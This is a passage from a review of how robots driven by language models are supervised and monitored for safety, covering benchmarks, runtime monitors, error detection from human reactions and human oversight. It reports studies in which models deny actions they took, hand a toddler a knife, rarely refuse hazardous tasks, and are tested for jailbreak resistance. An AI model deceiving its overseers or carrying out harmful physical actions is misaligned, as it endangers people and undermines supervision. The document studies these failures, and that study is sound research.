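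### Robot constitutions

RoboGuard's three rules are very general, so the model has to do most of the interpretation. A robot constitution is a longer list of rules that designers include in a model's prompt. Developers at Google DeepMind wrote one by hand for AutoRT, a system that directs many robots at once. But people who write rules at a desk tend to miss unusual dangers.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate rules from data. They used text and image generators to create undesirable situations based on images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. The resulting ASIMOV benchmark contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The language model proposed rules for such situations, and the researchers compiled these rules into constitutions of various lengths.

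A rule that prevents one accident may forbid something useful elsewhere, so the researchers also had the model amend the rules. The model describes a situation in which a rule would lead to the wrong decision, then rewrites the rule to handle it. For example, "never hand anyone a sharp object" would stop a robot from passing a knife to a cook. An amended version could allow the robot to hand a knife, handle first, to an adult who has asked for it. Each amendment makes the constitution more precise, but also longer and therefore harder for people to check.

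Human raters judged which behaviour was desirable, and the benchmark measures how often a model agrees with them. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed 84.3% of the time, averaged over normal use and tests in which the prompt pushed it towards bad behaviour. This was better than with no constitution or one written by people. Disagreeing with the raters in about one case in six is still too often for a supervisor working alone, although a benchmark built from accidents contains far more difficult cases than an ordinary day does.

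*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) applied the same idea to science fiction. A language model recalled decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 films, novels and other works, then generated 9,056 questions and more than 13,000 rules. When the researchers merged rules into a 128-rule constitution, the model rejected 1,446 candidates for overlapping with others and 579 for ethical problems. One rule, inspired by the play *R.U.R.*, allowed a robot to use violence against people in self-defence.

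People labelled answers to 51 of the questions. The model agreed with them 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. Under hostile prompts, the constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%. These scores cover only answers on which the human raters agreed, so they leave out the dilemmas that divide people. The model was also given a description of each situation, whereas a supervisor must first work out the situation from its sensors.

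### ASIMOV with pictures and videos

ASIMOV-2.0 tests more of that perception. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases its scenarios on reports from about 100 American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill in their mouth that came from a grandmother's pill case. The model must name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would reduce the risk.

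The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated images. Each image comes with a physical limit of the robot. For example, if the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, the model has to point to the objects the robot may lift. Five people answered the questions for each written scenario and video, and the researchers discarded cases on which the five disagreed too much.

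| Task | Material | Result for leading models in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | Text | 92.3% correct on average for the three largest models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Text | 74% correct at best |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | Text | 66% correct at best |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | Images | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |
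| Find the last moment to intervene | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The models were better at recognising dangers in text than at judging actions, which is a supervisor's main task. They also recognised dangers less well in videos than in text. This gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the timing task, the correct answer is the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, so any later intervention would fail. Yet the 56% includes answers up to half a second late, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time. Jindal and colleagues report early and late answers separately and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than GPT-5. They kept only the videos for which the human raters gave similar times, so the test leaves out accidents where the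 last moment to intervene is less obvious.

The models scored higher when they reasoned more, and also when they were trained on examples of reasoning about physical limits. But reasoning takes time, and the smaller models that could run quickly on a robot generally did worse. Designers therefore have to choose between a better model and a faster one, although a robot near a person may need a supervisor that is both good and fast.

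### Google DeepMind's tests in 2026

These models are now more than a year old, and Google DeepMind has since released further versions of the benchmark. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, this version tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible and asks a person for help. This is closer to supervision than answering questions about an injury, because the model can choose to stop or ask.

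At the same time, the company presented Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that can stop a robot when a person comes close and let it resume once the area is clear. Stopping whenever a person comes close would work for a robot tidying a room but would make handovers impossible.

ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November, tests whether users can get robot models to break their safety rules. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, a figure that does not measure permissiveness. At that rate, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed about once on average.

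Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, so that safety does not depend on the model alone. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. One safeguard should catch a hazard that another misses, but two that share a sensor could both miss it.

### Runtime governance

RoboGuard checks plans, but a plan that was safe at the start can become dangerous while the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor that stays active throughout. A language model can still plan the task, but it cannot command the robot directly and must request skills from a list, such as "grasp object". Each skill has a record of its preconditions, its risk level, and how to undo it.

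Suppose the planner sends a mobile robot to fetch an object from a workspace shared with people. An admission check confirms that the robot may use the grasping skill there. A policy check can allow the request, deny it, refer it to a person or modify it, for instance by reducing force and speed. While the arm moves, a watcher checks for violations and pauses the robot if someone comes too close. If the grip then starts to slip, a recovery component selects a safe way to reposition the object. The system records every decision so that investigators can later identify which rule allowed an action.

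This design can modify a request, which makes it more permissive than RoboGuard's published algorithm, which either accepts or replaces the whole plan. But its rules are explicit conditions, so someone must first translate "do not harm anyone" into forces, speeds and zones.

Qin and colleagues compared the design with other methods, running 1,000 simulated trials of each. The design blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for a fixed set of rules. It also detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution and recovered from 90.7% of failures. Their versions of AutoRT and RoboGuard blocked as many unauthorised actions but detected no violations during execution.

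These comparisons provide little evidence about RoboGuard itself. The researchers tested a substitute that checked each request twice against numerical limits, using stricter limits the second time. It did not use a language model to interpret rules in a scene, which is the part of RoboGuard that most needs testing. It also could not monitor execution, so it could not have detected any violations.

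The 61.3% detection rate mostly reflects the simulation's settings. Qin and colleagues gave the watcher a fixed probability of detecting a violation in each of four kinds of environment (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). These average 0.6, which they say explains the measured rate. When they varied the probability from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4%. Higher sensitivity on a real robot would also cause more false alarms, which this experiment did not measure.

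The watcher detected people coming too close in only 24.8% of cases. It used this signal in only one of its four settings, the one for spaces shared with people, so the low figure is also largely a consequence of the design. This could be a serious problem in practice, because the watcher would not react if someone walked into an area where the robot was using the wrong setting. Keeping a simple distance check active in every setting would be safer.

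No false rejections occurred, because the simulated requests were either clearly authorised or clearly not. The study's contribution is therefore its design, which shows how to combine checks before and during an action. Its detection rates can't predict how well a watcher would work with real cameras and people.

### RoboAssist and the handover

In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a layered design on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a simulated operating room. The robot fetches instruments, gauze and other supplies and hands them to a surgeon. A language model plans the robot's work and also serves as a task supervisor. It tracks the surgeon's progress separately from the robot's tasks and links the two with conditions. For example, the robot may have to wait for evidence that disinfection is complete before it delivers gauze. If the model predicts that disinfection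 will soon be finished, the robot can prepare the gauze but not hand it over.

RoboAssist replans only the part of the remaining work that a change affects. In 16 trials in which someone changed the order of the requested items, it completed 13, while a scripted program completed none. A version that replanned all the remaining work completed 11 and took 3.6 seconds to make a new plan, compared with 1.2 seconds for RoboAssist.

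Three safety layers act on the robot's movements:

- While the robot walks, a controller slows it as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon and stops it at the boundary.
- During a handover, the arm has to enter the surgeon's reach. A vision-language model watches the scene and makes the arm move away if the surgeon comes unexpectedly close or moves in a way that could be risky.
- A separate supervisor monitors the robot's body for abnormal forces, excessive joint speeds and persistent shaking. If it detects any of these, it stops the robot and keeps it stopped until someone outside the system allows it to continue.

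The body supervisor overrides the other two. It doesn't use the cameras, so it still works when the arm or an object blocks the view. Jia and colleagues tested this in places the cameras could not cover. The robot responded protectively in two of five trials with the body supervisor off and in all five with it on. If the supervisor made no difference, seven successes in ten trials would still be split this way about one time in twelve. The result is believable mainly because a force sensor can detect contact outside the cameras' view.

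The difference in speed is much clearer. The body supervisor took about 20 milliseconds to respond to a force, and the vision-language monitor took 4.8 seconds to respond to a visible hazard. The researchers caution that the two times are not directly comparable because they start from different events. But a hand moving at 1 metre per second, as in the coffee example, would travel almost 5 metres in 4.8 seconds. The monitor can respond to a surgeon who leans in and stays there, but it is too slow to respond to a sudden reach.

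The body supervisor is fast enough, but it responds to force only after contact has begun. The vision-language monitor is too slow to stop a quick movement before then. A distance sensor with a simple stopping rule could cover this gap, as long as the rule still allowed the slow approach that a handover requires.

### From judging a scene to stopping a robot

Tests on pictured scenes leave out much of a supervisor's work. A supervisor has to notice danger in time to act, without a question that points to it, and raise no alarm when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checked the scene once a second for eight hours and raised a false alarm in 1% of its checks would interrupt the robot 288 times. The ASIMOV-2.0 videos show scenes turning from safe to unsafe, so they don't test how a model would perform over hours of ordinary activity.

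In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models from Anthropic in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

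In 62 of 100 simulations of another situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. Such denials also matter for human supervision, because a remote supervisor may have little to go on except the robot's own report. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark from a group called Robocurve in which three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, attempted five hazardous tasks with real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The count does not show how many of the other 278 attempts would have hurt someone, since an arm can also fail through clumsiness. It does show that newer models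 do not reliably refuse dangerous work when they control a machine. The GPT-4o planner in the RoboGuard study had rejected nearly all plain harmful requests, though its tasks were different and it produced plans instead of arm movements.

In both tests, the model was controlling the robot, not supervising it. A separate guard would have an easier job in one respect, because it would only have to judge actions, not carry them out. Its designers could also shield it from the user's instructions, as in RoboGuard. But if it used the same camera and a similar model, it could mistake the knife for a spoon, as the controller did. A fair test would put such a guard on a moving robot among people who behave unpredictably, and measure how early it intervened and how often it stopped the robot unnecessarily.

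## Experiments on detecting errors from people's reactions

If a robot picked up a knife instead of a spoon, a person at the table would probably notice, and might frown, laugh or say "oh no". Researchers call such reactions social signals. A supervision system that recognised them could detect errors that the robot's own sensors miss. It also would not need a separate rule for each kind of error, because people may frown at both a wrong delivery and a dropped cup.

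To detect a robot's error from a person's reaction, the supervisor depends on the person noticing the error and visibly or audibly reacting to it. The supervisor then has to recognise the reaction and work out that it concerns the robot and not, say, a message on the person's phone.

### Technical failures and broken social norms

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, define a failure as behaviour that deviates from what is ideal, normal or correct. A failure results from an error, which is a bad state inside the system, and a fault causes the error. For example, poor lighting (the fault) may cause an error in face recognition, so that the robot greets the wrong person (the failure). Behaviour that only seems wrong to the person also counts as a failure, even if every component works as designed. *Helping or watching it happen*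 (2026), a study of a turn-taking game, instead uses "error" and "failure" interchangeably because it is often unclear where a breakdown began.

Honig and Oron-Gilad divide failures into technical failures, which come from the robot's hardware or software, and interaction failures, which arise from uncertainty in dealing with people, other machines or the surroundings. Interaction failures include human mistakes and violations of social norms, such as looking away from someone while talking to them. The scheme rates how severely a failure affects the robot's functioning separately from its social severity, because a robot that keeps interrupting may work perfectly and still permanently alienate people.

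Their model then describes how a person processes a failure. A sign of the failure has to reach the person, who must pay attention to it, understand it, decide what to do and act. A problem at any stage affects the later ones. A robot that detects its own fault can help by flashing a light or explaining the problem. But a robot may have no indication that it has broken a social norm. It then cannot warn anyone, and the person's reaction may be the only sign available to a supervisor.

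Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined how people react to robots' errors in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*. They analysed 201 videos from five experiments, in which robots served drinks, assembled toys with a partner, asked pedestrians for directions or learned a movement from a person guiding their arms. The videos contain 578 error situations. The researchers classed 427 as violations of social norms, such as asking for directions again after the pedestrian had given them, and 151 as technical failures, such as dropping an object.

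| Average number per error situation | Broken social norm | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Audible laughs | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Looks at the experimenter | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Sentences meant to move the task forward | 0.37 | 0.24 |

People tended to keep talking to the robot when it broke a norm, but more often turned to the experimenter when it had a technical failure. One customer smiled and laughed while the bartender robot repeatedly asked a friend for the same order. The customer stopped smiling as soon as the experimenter said the system had an error, although the robot kept asking.

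Smiles are therefore hard to interpret. Giuliani and colleagues suspect that many of the smiles expressed frustration, and cite an experiment in which 90% of people smiled while struggling with a web form designed to annoy them. But some may have been genuine, since the same group later found that people liked a deliberately faulty robot better than a flawless one, according to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a 2023 workshop report. Attention is also hard to interpret. Participants often looked back and forth between the robot and other people or objects, so a quality-of-interaction score that rewards looking at the robot could rise during an error.

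People also laughed far more when an experimenter was in view, about once in every five error situations compared with once in a hundred. The difference partly reflects the tasks, since the experimenter was hidden in the assembly experiment and visible at the bar. But people also smiled and laughed more in groups than alone, so a robot that works with one person at home would have fewer of these reactions to detect errors from. The counts cover only error situations, and estimating a supervisor's false alarms would also require data on how often people smile at a robot that is doing well.

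### A robot that pauses and asks

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a supervisor that uses people's reactions to detect errors while the robot is working. Earlier researchers had mostly analysed recordings afterwards. The system treats a reaction only as a sign of a possible error, and the person decides whether one occurred.

Cameras record the person's face, and a program extracts action units, which are small, defined facial movements such as raising the eyebrows. A classifier trained on people's reactions to robot errors estimates at each moment whether the expression indicates an error. If the result is positive for more than half of a four-second window, the system flags a possible error. A language model also sorts each spoken remark into categories, such as a request, a report of an error, or a reaction that might indicate an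 error without reporting it.

The system then ignores the suspected error unless the robot was moving at the time or had moved in the previous three seconds, which filters out many smiles and frowns unrelated to the robot. If the suspected error passes this check, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" The designers made sure it never asks outright whether it has made an error, because that might lead people to think it is error-prone.

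If the person says all is well, the system raises the threshold for facial reactions, so that someone who often frowns in concentration gets fewer questions. The threshold then gradually returns to its old value. If the person confirms an error, the threshold stays the same, and the robot apologises and carries out a preprogrammed recovery. People can also report an error in their own words at any time.

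Stiber and colleagues assigned 14 people to this system and 14 to a version that only waited for reports. Everyone first built a bench from pipes that the robot handed over, then told the robot how to pack food and office supplies into two boxes. In the first task, the robot failed to grasp one pipe and fetched another in the wrong colour. In the second, it put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies and froze for seven seconds while holding a pair of earbuds. The researchers had trained the facial classifier on a different assembly task, but not on any packing task.

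| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay when the robot only waited for reports | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Mean delay with the full system | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| – errors it detected from a reaction | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| – errors the person reported | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |
| Share of errors it detected from a reaction | 38.5% | 53.8% |

The full system was about two seconds faster in both tasks. The evidence is weaker for packing, where the result only just reaches statistical significance, and the test treats several errors by one robot in front of one person as independent. The delay is measured only up to the first suspicion of an error, before the question and answer, although by then the robot is about to pause.

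People who used the full system also seemed to report errors sooner. Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot that asks questions encourages people to speak up. This is plausible, and one participant had not planned to report an error until the robot asked. But the system's design would produce some of this difference anyway. When someone is slow to report an error, the facial classifier has more time to detect it first, so the slowest reports drop out of the average. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

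After the assembly task, participants rated the full system higher for handling errors (a median of 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5 for the other version) and rated its robot a better teammate. Some people liked being asked even when nothing was wrong. However, the study does not count these false alarms, so it is unclear how many unnecessary questions people tolerated in exchange for the two seconds. Most of the errors were planned. Each person also took part in only one session of about 50 minutes, and the ratings might be quite different after a month of unnecessary questions.

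The full system detected every error in both tasks, but this result includes errors people reported out loud and counts only errors that participants later said they had noticed. If nobody saw the nuts go into the wrong box, the error would not appear in the results.

The motion check also has a drawback. When the robot froze with the earbuds, it would have passed the check for only the first three seconds. If a person waited four seconds before frowning, the system would ignore the frown. A designer could fix this by adding a timer for unexpected pauses, which needs no facial recognition.

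### Mistakes that leave no trace on the face

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock et al., 2025) reports a much worse result in conversation. Forty people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much, left out information or made an irrelevant comment. After each reply to the robot, participants pressed a button to indicate whether its utterance had been a mistake. The researchers used these answers as the ground truth instead of assuming that people had noticed every planned mistake. Participants marked 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

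The detection program selected the moments in each exchange when the face moved most and passed them to a neural network. Janssens and colleagues measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exchange. The best of many versions scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

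To find out whether the program was at fault, they trained the same kind of network on 139 short internet clips of people who looked either clearly confused or neutral. It then reached an AUC of 0.78. Its accuracy was about 70%, but labelling every clip "confused" would have done equally well, because 70% of the clips showed confusion. Still, the AUC suggests that the network can learn to recognise confusion when it is obvious.

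Next, 17 people watched 20 of the exchanges with the robot on mute and tried to spot the mistakes. They were right 56% of the time on average, and agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. They saw each exchange in full, so poor selection of moments cannot explain their results. The test was small, with only six mistakes among the 20 exchanges, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it.

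The experiment may have made people less expressive than usual, because they could press a button instead of frowning, the robot never responded to frowns, and they had nothing at stake in the recipes. Janssens and colleagues also left out the sound, and a person who keeps a straight face may still say "that's not what I asked".

### The ERR@HRI challenges

Having several teams compete on the same data is one way to find out whether better programs would help. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, released data from almost 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both based on large language models. The conversations included planning a trip, discussing a medical complaint and debating a political question. To protect the participants' privacy, the organisers published measurements of faces, heads and speech instead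 of the recordings.

In the first task, programs had to detect when the robot deviated from its intended behaviour, for instance by interrupting or failing to respond. In the second, they had to detect when the user tried to correct the robot, such as by cutting in to change the subject. Human coders found 414 deviations and 224 attempted corrections.

The organisers' own program, the baseline for the competition, had these results on 20 sessions with people it had not encountered in training:

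| | Robot deviates from its design | User tries to correct the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases detected | 39.5% | 29.0% |
| False alarms | 163 | 97 |
| F1 score | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The F1 score combines the share of cases detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect program scores 1. These figures imply that only about one alarm in six was correct in the first task and one in twelve in the second. If the 20 sessions were of average length, the program raised about 52 false alarms an hour in the first task. A robot that paused to ask a question at each one would interrupt the conversation needlessly almost once a minute.

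Two teams beat the baseline in each task, but the organisers' paper does not give their scores. It reports 97% accuracy for the baseline in the second task, which means very little because only about 3% of the three-second windows contained a correction. A program that never raised an alarm would also be about 97% accurate.

For the next round, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) released webcam videos of people who watched clips of robots and humans at home. One task was to tell from a viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure. The baseline scored 0.502 on an F1 measure that gives failures and normal clips equal weight, largely by answering "failure" nearly every time. In the other task, the clips stopped before the outcome and viewers predicted whether things would end well. Programs had to infer this prediction from about two seconds of video. The baseline's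 AUC was 0.564, slightly better than guessing.

Three teams submitted valid programs, and each beat the baseline in at least one task, but the baseline scores were so low that beating them does not make a program reliable. Even a program with a perfect score in the anticipation task would detect only what the viewer expected, and viewers can be wrong about what a robot will do.

### Confusion and frustration at a crash cart

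*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting closer to one where errors could hurt someone. The researchers took crash carts, the trolleys in which hospitals keep emergency drugs and equipment, and fitted them with lights and a voice that directed people to the right drawer. A person standing nearby secretly controlled the cart while pretending only to monitor it. Twelve healthcare workers used a cart in a hospital, though not in a real emergency, and 29 other people used one in a laboratory.

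The operator introduced four kinds of failure, based on three years of observing crash-cart robots:

- In a speech failure, the cart said "Open the drawer" without saying which one.
- In a timing failure, it responded three seconds late.
- In a search failure, it directed the person to the wrong drawer.
- In a comprehension failure, it said that it had not understood.

The dataset has 214 samples with facial movements, head positions, transcripts and people's own accounts of how they felt. In the 189 samples with a single clear condition, people most often reported confusion (31%), annoyance (26%) and frustration (20%) after a failure. They also felt less in control than when the cart worked.

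A supervisor needs outside help to detect some of these failures more than others. A cart that says it has not understood has already detected the problem, and a clock can detect a late response. But the cart cannot detect on its own that it has named the wrong drawer. People reported confusion most often after speech and search failures (a little over a third of cases each), where their reactions would be most useful to a supervisor.

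Other results point to difficulties in detecting errors from reactions. Surprise was the most common feeling after a success, perhaps because most of the other attempts had failed. A program that treated a surprised face as a sign of error would often stop the cart when it had succeeded. Reactions also changed within a session of a few minutes, so a detector trained on first reactions may miss later ones. Confusion made up 45% of answers in the first trial and then fell, while frustration rose to 28% in the fourth.

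Participants reported these emotions afterwards, and the study does not test whether a program can detect them from the recordings. Given the results with Furhat, detecting them may be difficult, especially with doctors and nurses who are used to keeping calm in front of patients.

Batra and colleagues also asked how the cart should have recovered. People most often answered that it should ask the person to repeat or clarify the request, or admit the mistake and correct it. They mentioned spoken responses more often than lights or other signals, but the size of this preference is uncertain because early participants could choose only spoken options and the published counts of non-verbal choices range from 10 to 219.

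### Why the results differ

A failed grasp is easy to see and happens at a definite moment, and the person who needs the pipe has a reason to care. The point at which a robot has said too much about a recipe is much less clear, and a polite listener may just wait for it to finish. Janssens and colleagues discuss an earlier program whose results fit this explanation. It used only people's head and shoulder movements, and it detected technical failures with an AUC of up to 0.66 but did worse when the robot broke social norms.

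However, physical errors do not always provoke a visible reaction. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo et al., 2025), actors in mirrored sunglasses played a trainee robot that sorted clothes. For 26 of the 42 participants, the "robot" made deliberate errors with six of the twelve items, most often by dropping clothes in the wrong basket. Some people laughed loudly, while others showed no visible reaction and calmly repeated the instruction in more detail. Reactions usually weakened as the errors went on. One person laughed, smiled and bent forward at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Some participants apologised, apparently because they thought their instructions had been unclear. The calm corrections suggest that speech can reveal an error when a person's face does not, though people might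 behave differently with a real robot.

The experimenters also counted errors differently. Janssens and colleagues counted whatever users judged to be a mistake, including mistakes they never mentioned. Cao and colleagues relied on observers, and their second task included only corrections that observers could detect. The low score on that task therefore cannot be explained by people hiding their reactions, and the program must have missed signals that were present. *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) points out that researchers usually decide what counts as an error, although participants may find the same behaviour appropriate. Even Giuliani and colleagues' two coders disagreed at first, because one judged the robots as machines and the other as social partners.

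The biggest difference is probably that Janssens and colleagues' program had to decide from the face alone, while Stiber and colleagues' system could ask the person whether something was wrong. It could act on weak evidence of an error because a false alarm led only to a pause and a question, and if it missed a reaction, the person could still speak up. The 100% detection rate therefore measures the camera, the question and the spoken report together. Comparing Stiber and colleagues' facial classifier with the one for Furhat would require knowing how often it flagged an error when nothing was wrong.

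This suggests that, in conversation, a robot could ask for feedback at points where a misunderstanding would matter, such as before it moves on to the next step of a recipe, instead of checking every face for doubt. Janssens and colleagues also recommend prompting people for feedback where the robot needs it.

### Whether a reaction comes in time

A supervisor that waits for a person's reaction can prevent harm only if it detects the reaction and intervenes before the harm occurs. This is far too slow for collisions. The fastest average detection time in Stiber and colleagues' experiment was 4.04 seconds, for spoken reports during packing. In that time, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, as in the coffee example, would travel about 2 metres. Faster computers would not solve the problem, because the person must first see the error and react, and the facial classifier then needs more than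 two seconds' worth of expressions that suggest an error before it raises an alarm. Shortening this window would save time, but the classifier would mistake more passing smiles and frowns for signs of an error.

Some people react before the error is complete. One participant in Barnard and colleagues' study said "No, not that one" when the actor was about to drop an item in the wrong basket. A robot that stops at the word "no" could use such a warning without facial recognition. Detecting silent anticipation would be more valuable, but the low baseline score in the 2026 challenge gives little reason to rely on it yet.

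Detecting errors from people's reactions is more promising when an error takes time to cause harm. If a crash cart directs a nurse to the wrong drawer, the patient is in danger only once someone gives them the wrong drug. If the nurse looks puzzled a few seconds after the drawer opens, the cart could still have time to ask which drug they need and correct itself. This works only if the nurse notices the error. If two ampoules look alike, nobody may react, and a barcode scanner would be a much better safeguard.

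Designers should therefore use people's reactions only to make a robot more cautious. A worried face can be a reason to slow the arm down, but a calm face doesn't show that it is safe to speed up, since so many people stay calm when a robot makes a mistake. Pausing must also leave the robot in a safe state, which is easy when it is packing boxes but not when it is helping someone out of a chair.

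Reactions that come too late to help one person can still help the next person. If people keep looking puzzled when a gripper holds on to a cup, the designers may discover that its release rule needs changing. Stiber and colleagues' system uses the answers to its questions only to adjust a threshold, but they propose also using the answers to retrain the classifier. That would work only as long as people keep reacting. Reactions weakened in the laundry experiment, which makes it doubtful that people would still react after months with the same robot.

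## Studies of people as supervisors

A person with a control screen or a stop button can change the robot's behaviour directly, whereas a puzzled expression can only alert the robot's software to a possible problem. Many designers rely on this direct control when other supervisors fail. How well it works depends largely on how much the person has to watch and on what the robot does if they don't respond.

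### Four forms of human supervision

| Form | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full remote control | Selects every action | The robot does nothing |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each proposed action | The robot waits |
| Intervention by exception | Watches, and steps in when something looks wrong | The robot carries on |
| Help at the robot's request | Answers when the robot asks | The robot waits, turns to something else or goes ahead, depending on the design |

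Approval and intervention by exception can look the same on a screen, because in both the robot may announce an action that the person can reject. They differ when the person is busy or distracted. MammoBot's arms wait until the radiographer approves a movement, whereas a robot supervised by exception would start moving.

### What the therapist in DREAM could change

The DREAM project's robot helped autistic children practise imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). The first trials used full remote control. In *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children*, Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017) consider this too costly in the long run because it takes an extra person to operate the robot. They also reject full autonomy because every action has to suit the child's state and the goals of the therapy.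 They chose supervised autonomy, in which the therapist sets the goals and oversees the robot as it works towards them.

In the system described in DREAM's *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019), therapists wrote a script for each exercise, with the robot's actions and the responses they expected from the child. The program normally proposed the next step of the script on the therapist's screen. The robot carried it out after a delay, unless the therapist started it sooner or chose another action. For example, if the child lost interest, the therapist could make the robot try to regain the child's attention before continuing.

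This is intervention by exception with advance notice. If a proposal appeared while the therapist was comforting the child, the robot would carry it out by default. A longer delay would give the therapist more time to object but would leave the child waiting for a response. DREAM never built the subsystem meant to block distressing actions, so the therapist had to catch any unsuitable proposal.

*Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) gives interim results from a randomised trial that compared this system with standard treatment by a human therapist. Of 27 children, 21 had completed the trial. Both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking, with no significant difference between them, but with so few children the trial could easily have missed a real one. The results also don't show how much the supervision contributed, because the paper doesn't report how often therapists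 overrode the robot. Even if it did, a low number could mean either that the robot's proposals were good or that the therapists had stopped checking them.

Four therapists who had used the system for an average of six months rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. They found automatic detection of children's behaviour reduced their burden, but they wanted it to be more accurate. The program identified facial expressions correctly only about 64% of the time.

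### Workload and accepted suggestions

DREAM's researchers hoped to reduce the supervisor's work further with a learning method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). SPARC learns from the supervisor's choices, so its suggestions should need fewer corrections over time. It was not part of the core of the therapy system, and the researchers tested it in other settings.

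In an early test, a second robot running a model of a child took the child's place. According to DREAM, people who supervised a learning robot did about as well at the task as people who supervised a non-learning one, but they intervened less often and felt they had less work.

The results were different when Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested SPARC with real children, in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*. The children were 8 to 10 years old and came from two English primary schools. A Nao robot helped each child with a game about food chains, in which the child had to feed animals to keep them alive. The robot had 655 possible actions, such as encouraging the child or moving an animal closer to its food. With 25 of the children, a psychology PhD student used a tablet to teach the robot. When the robot suggested an action, it carried it out after a short delay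 unless she cancelled it.

Senft and colleagues measured the teacher's workload by counting the robot's suggestions she accepted, those she rejected and the actions she chose herself. They expected acceptances to rise and the other two counts to fall, but none of the three changed significantly over the 25 sessions. The teacher nevertheless said that her workload had decreased. According to her diary, she cancelled all suggestions in one early session to avoid inappropriate ones. Later she found the robot easy to control but still tended to reject its suggestions "even when they are valid".

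The share of accepted actions is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a robot's suggestions. Senft and colleagues think the workload stayed constant mainly because the robot made suggestions too often, sometimes leaving the teacher too little time to judge them. Automatic execution makes this worse, because a supervisor without time to judge a suggestion has to cancel it to be safe. If the robot waited for approval, she could ignore the suggestion, but the robot would then do less for the child.

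The robot later worked with 25 other children without supervision. It timed its actions much as the teacher had, but used some kinds of action more often and others less often. Children found more correct pairings of animals and food with the supervised or unsupervised robot than with a robot that only gave instructions, but they did not learn measurably more. These results give little reason to remove the supervisor from therapy, where a single unsuitable action could distress a child. The study had only one teacher, and another might have trusted the robot sooner.

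### A robot that asks for help when its confidence is low

In *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021) let either the robot or its supervisor start an intervention. The robot requests help when a computed measure of its confidence falls below a threshold. A robot can be wrong without any internal sign of a problem, so the supervisor still has to check its behaviour and can step in without a request.

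They first applied JISA to a robot that maps a building. The mapping program keeps many guesses about the robot's position, each with a weight w that reflects how well it fits the sensor readings. The weights add up to 1. The measure of confidence is the effective number of guesses:

N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

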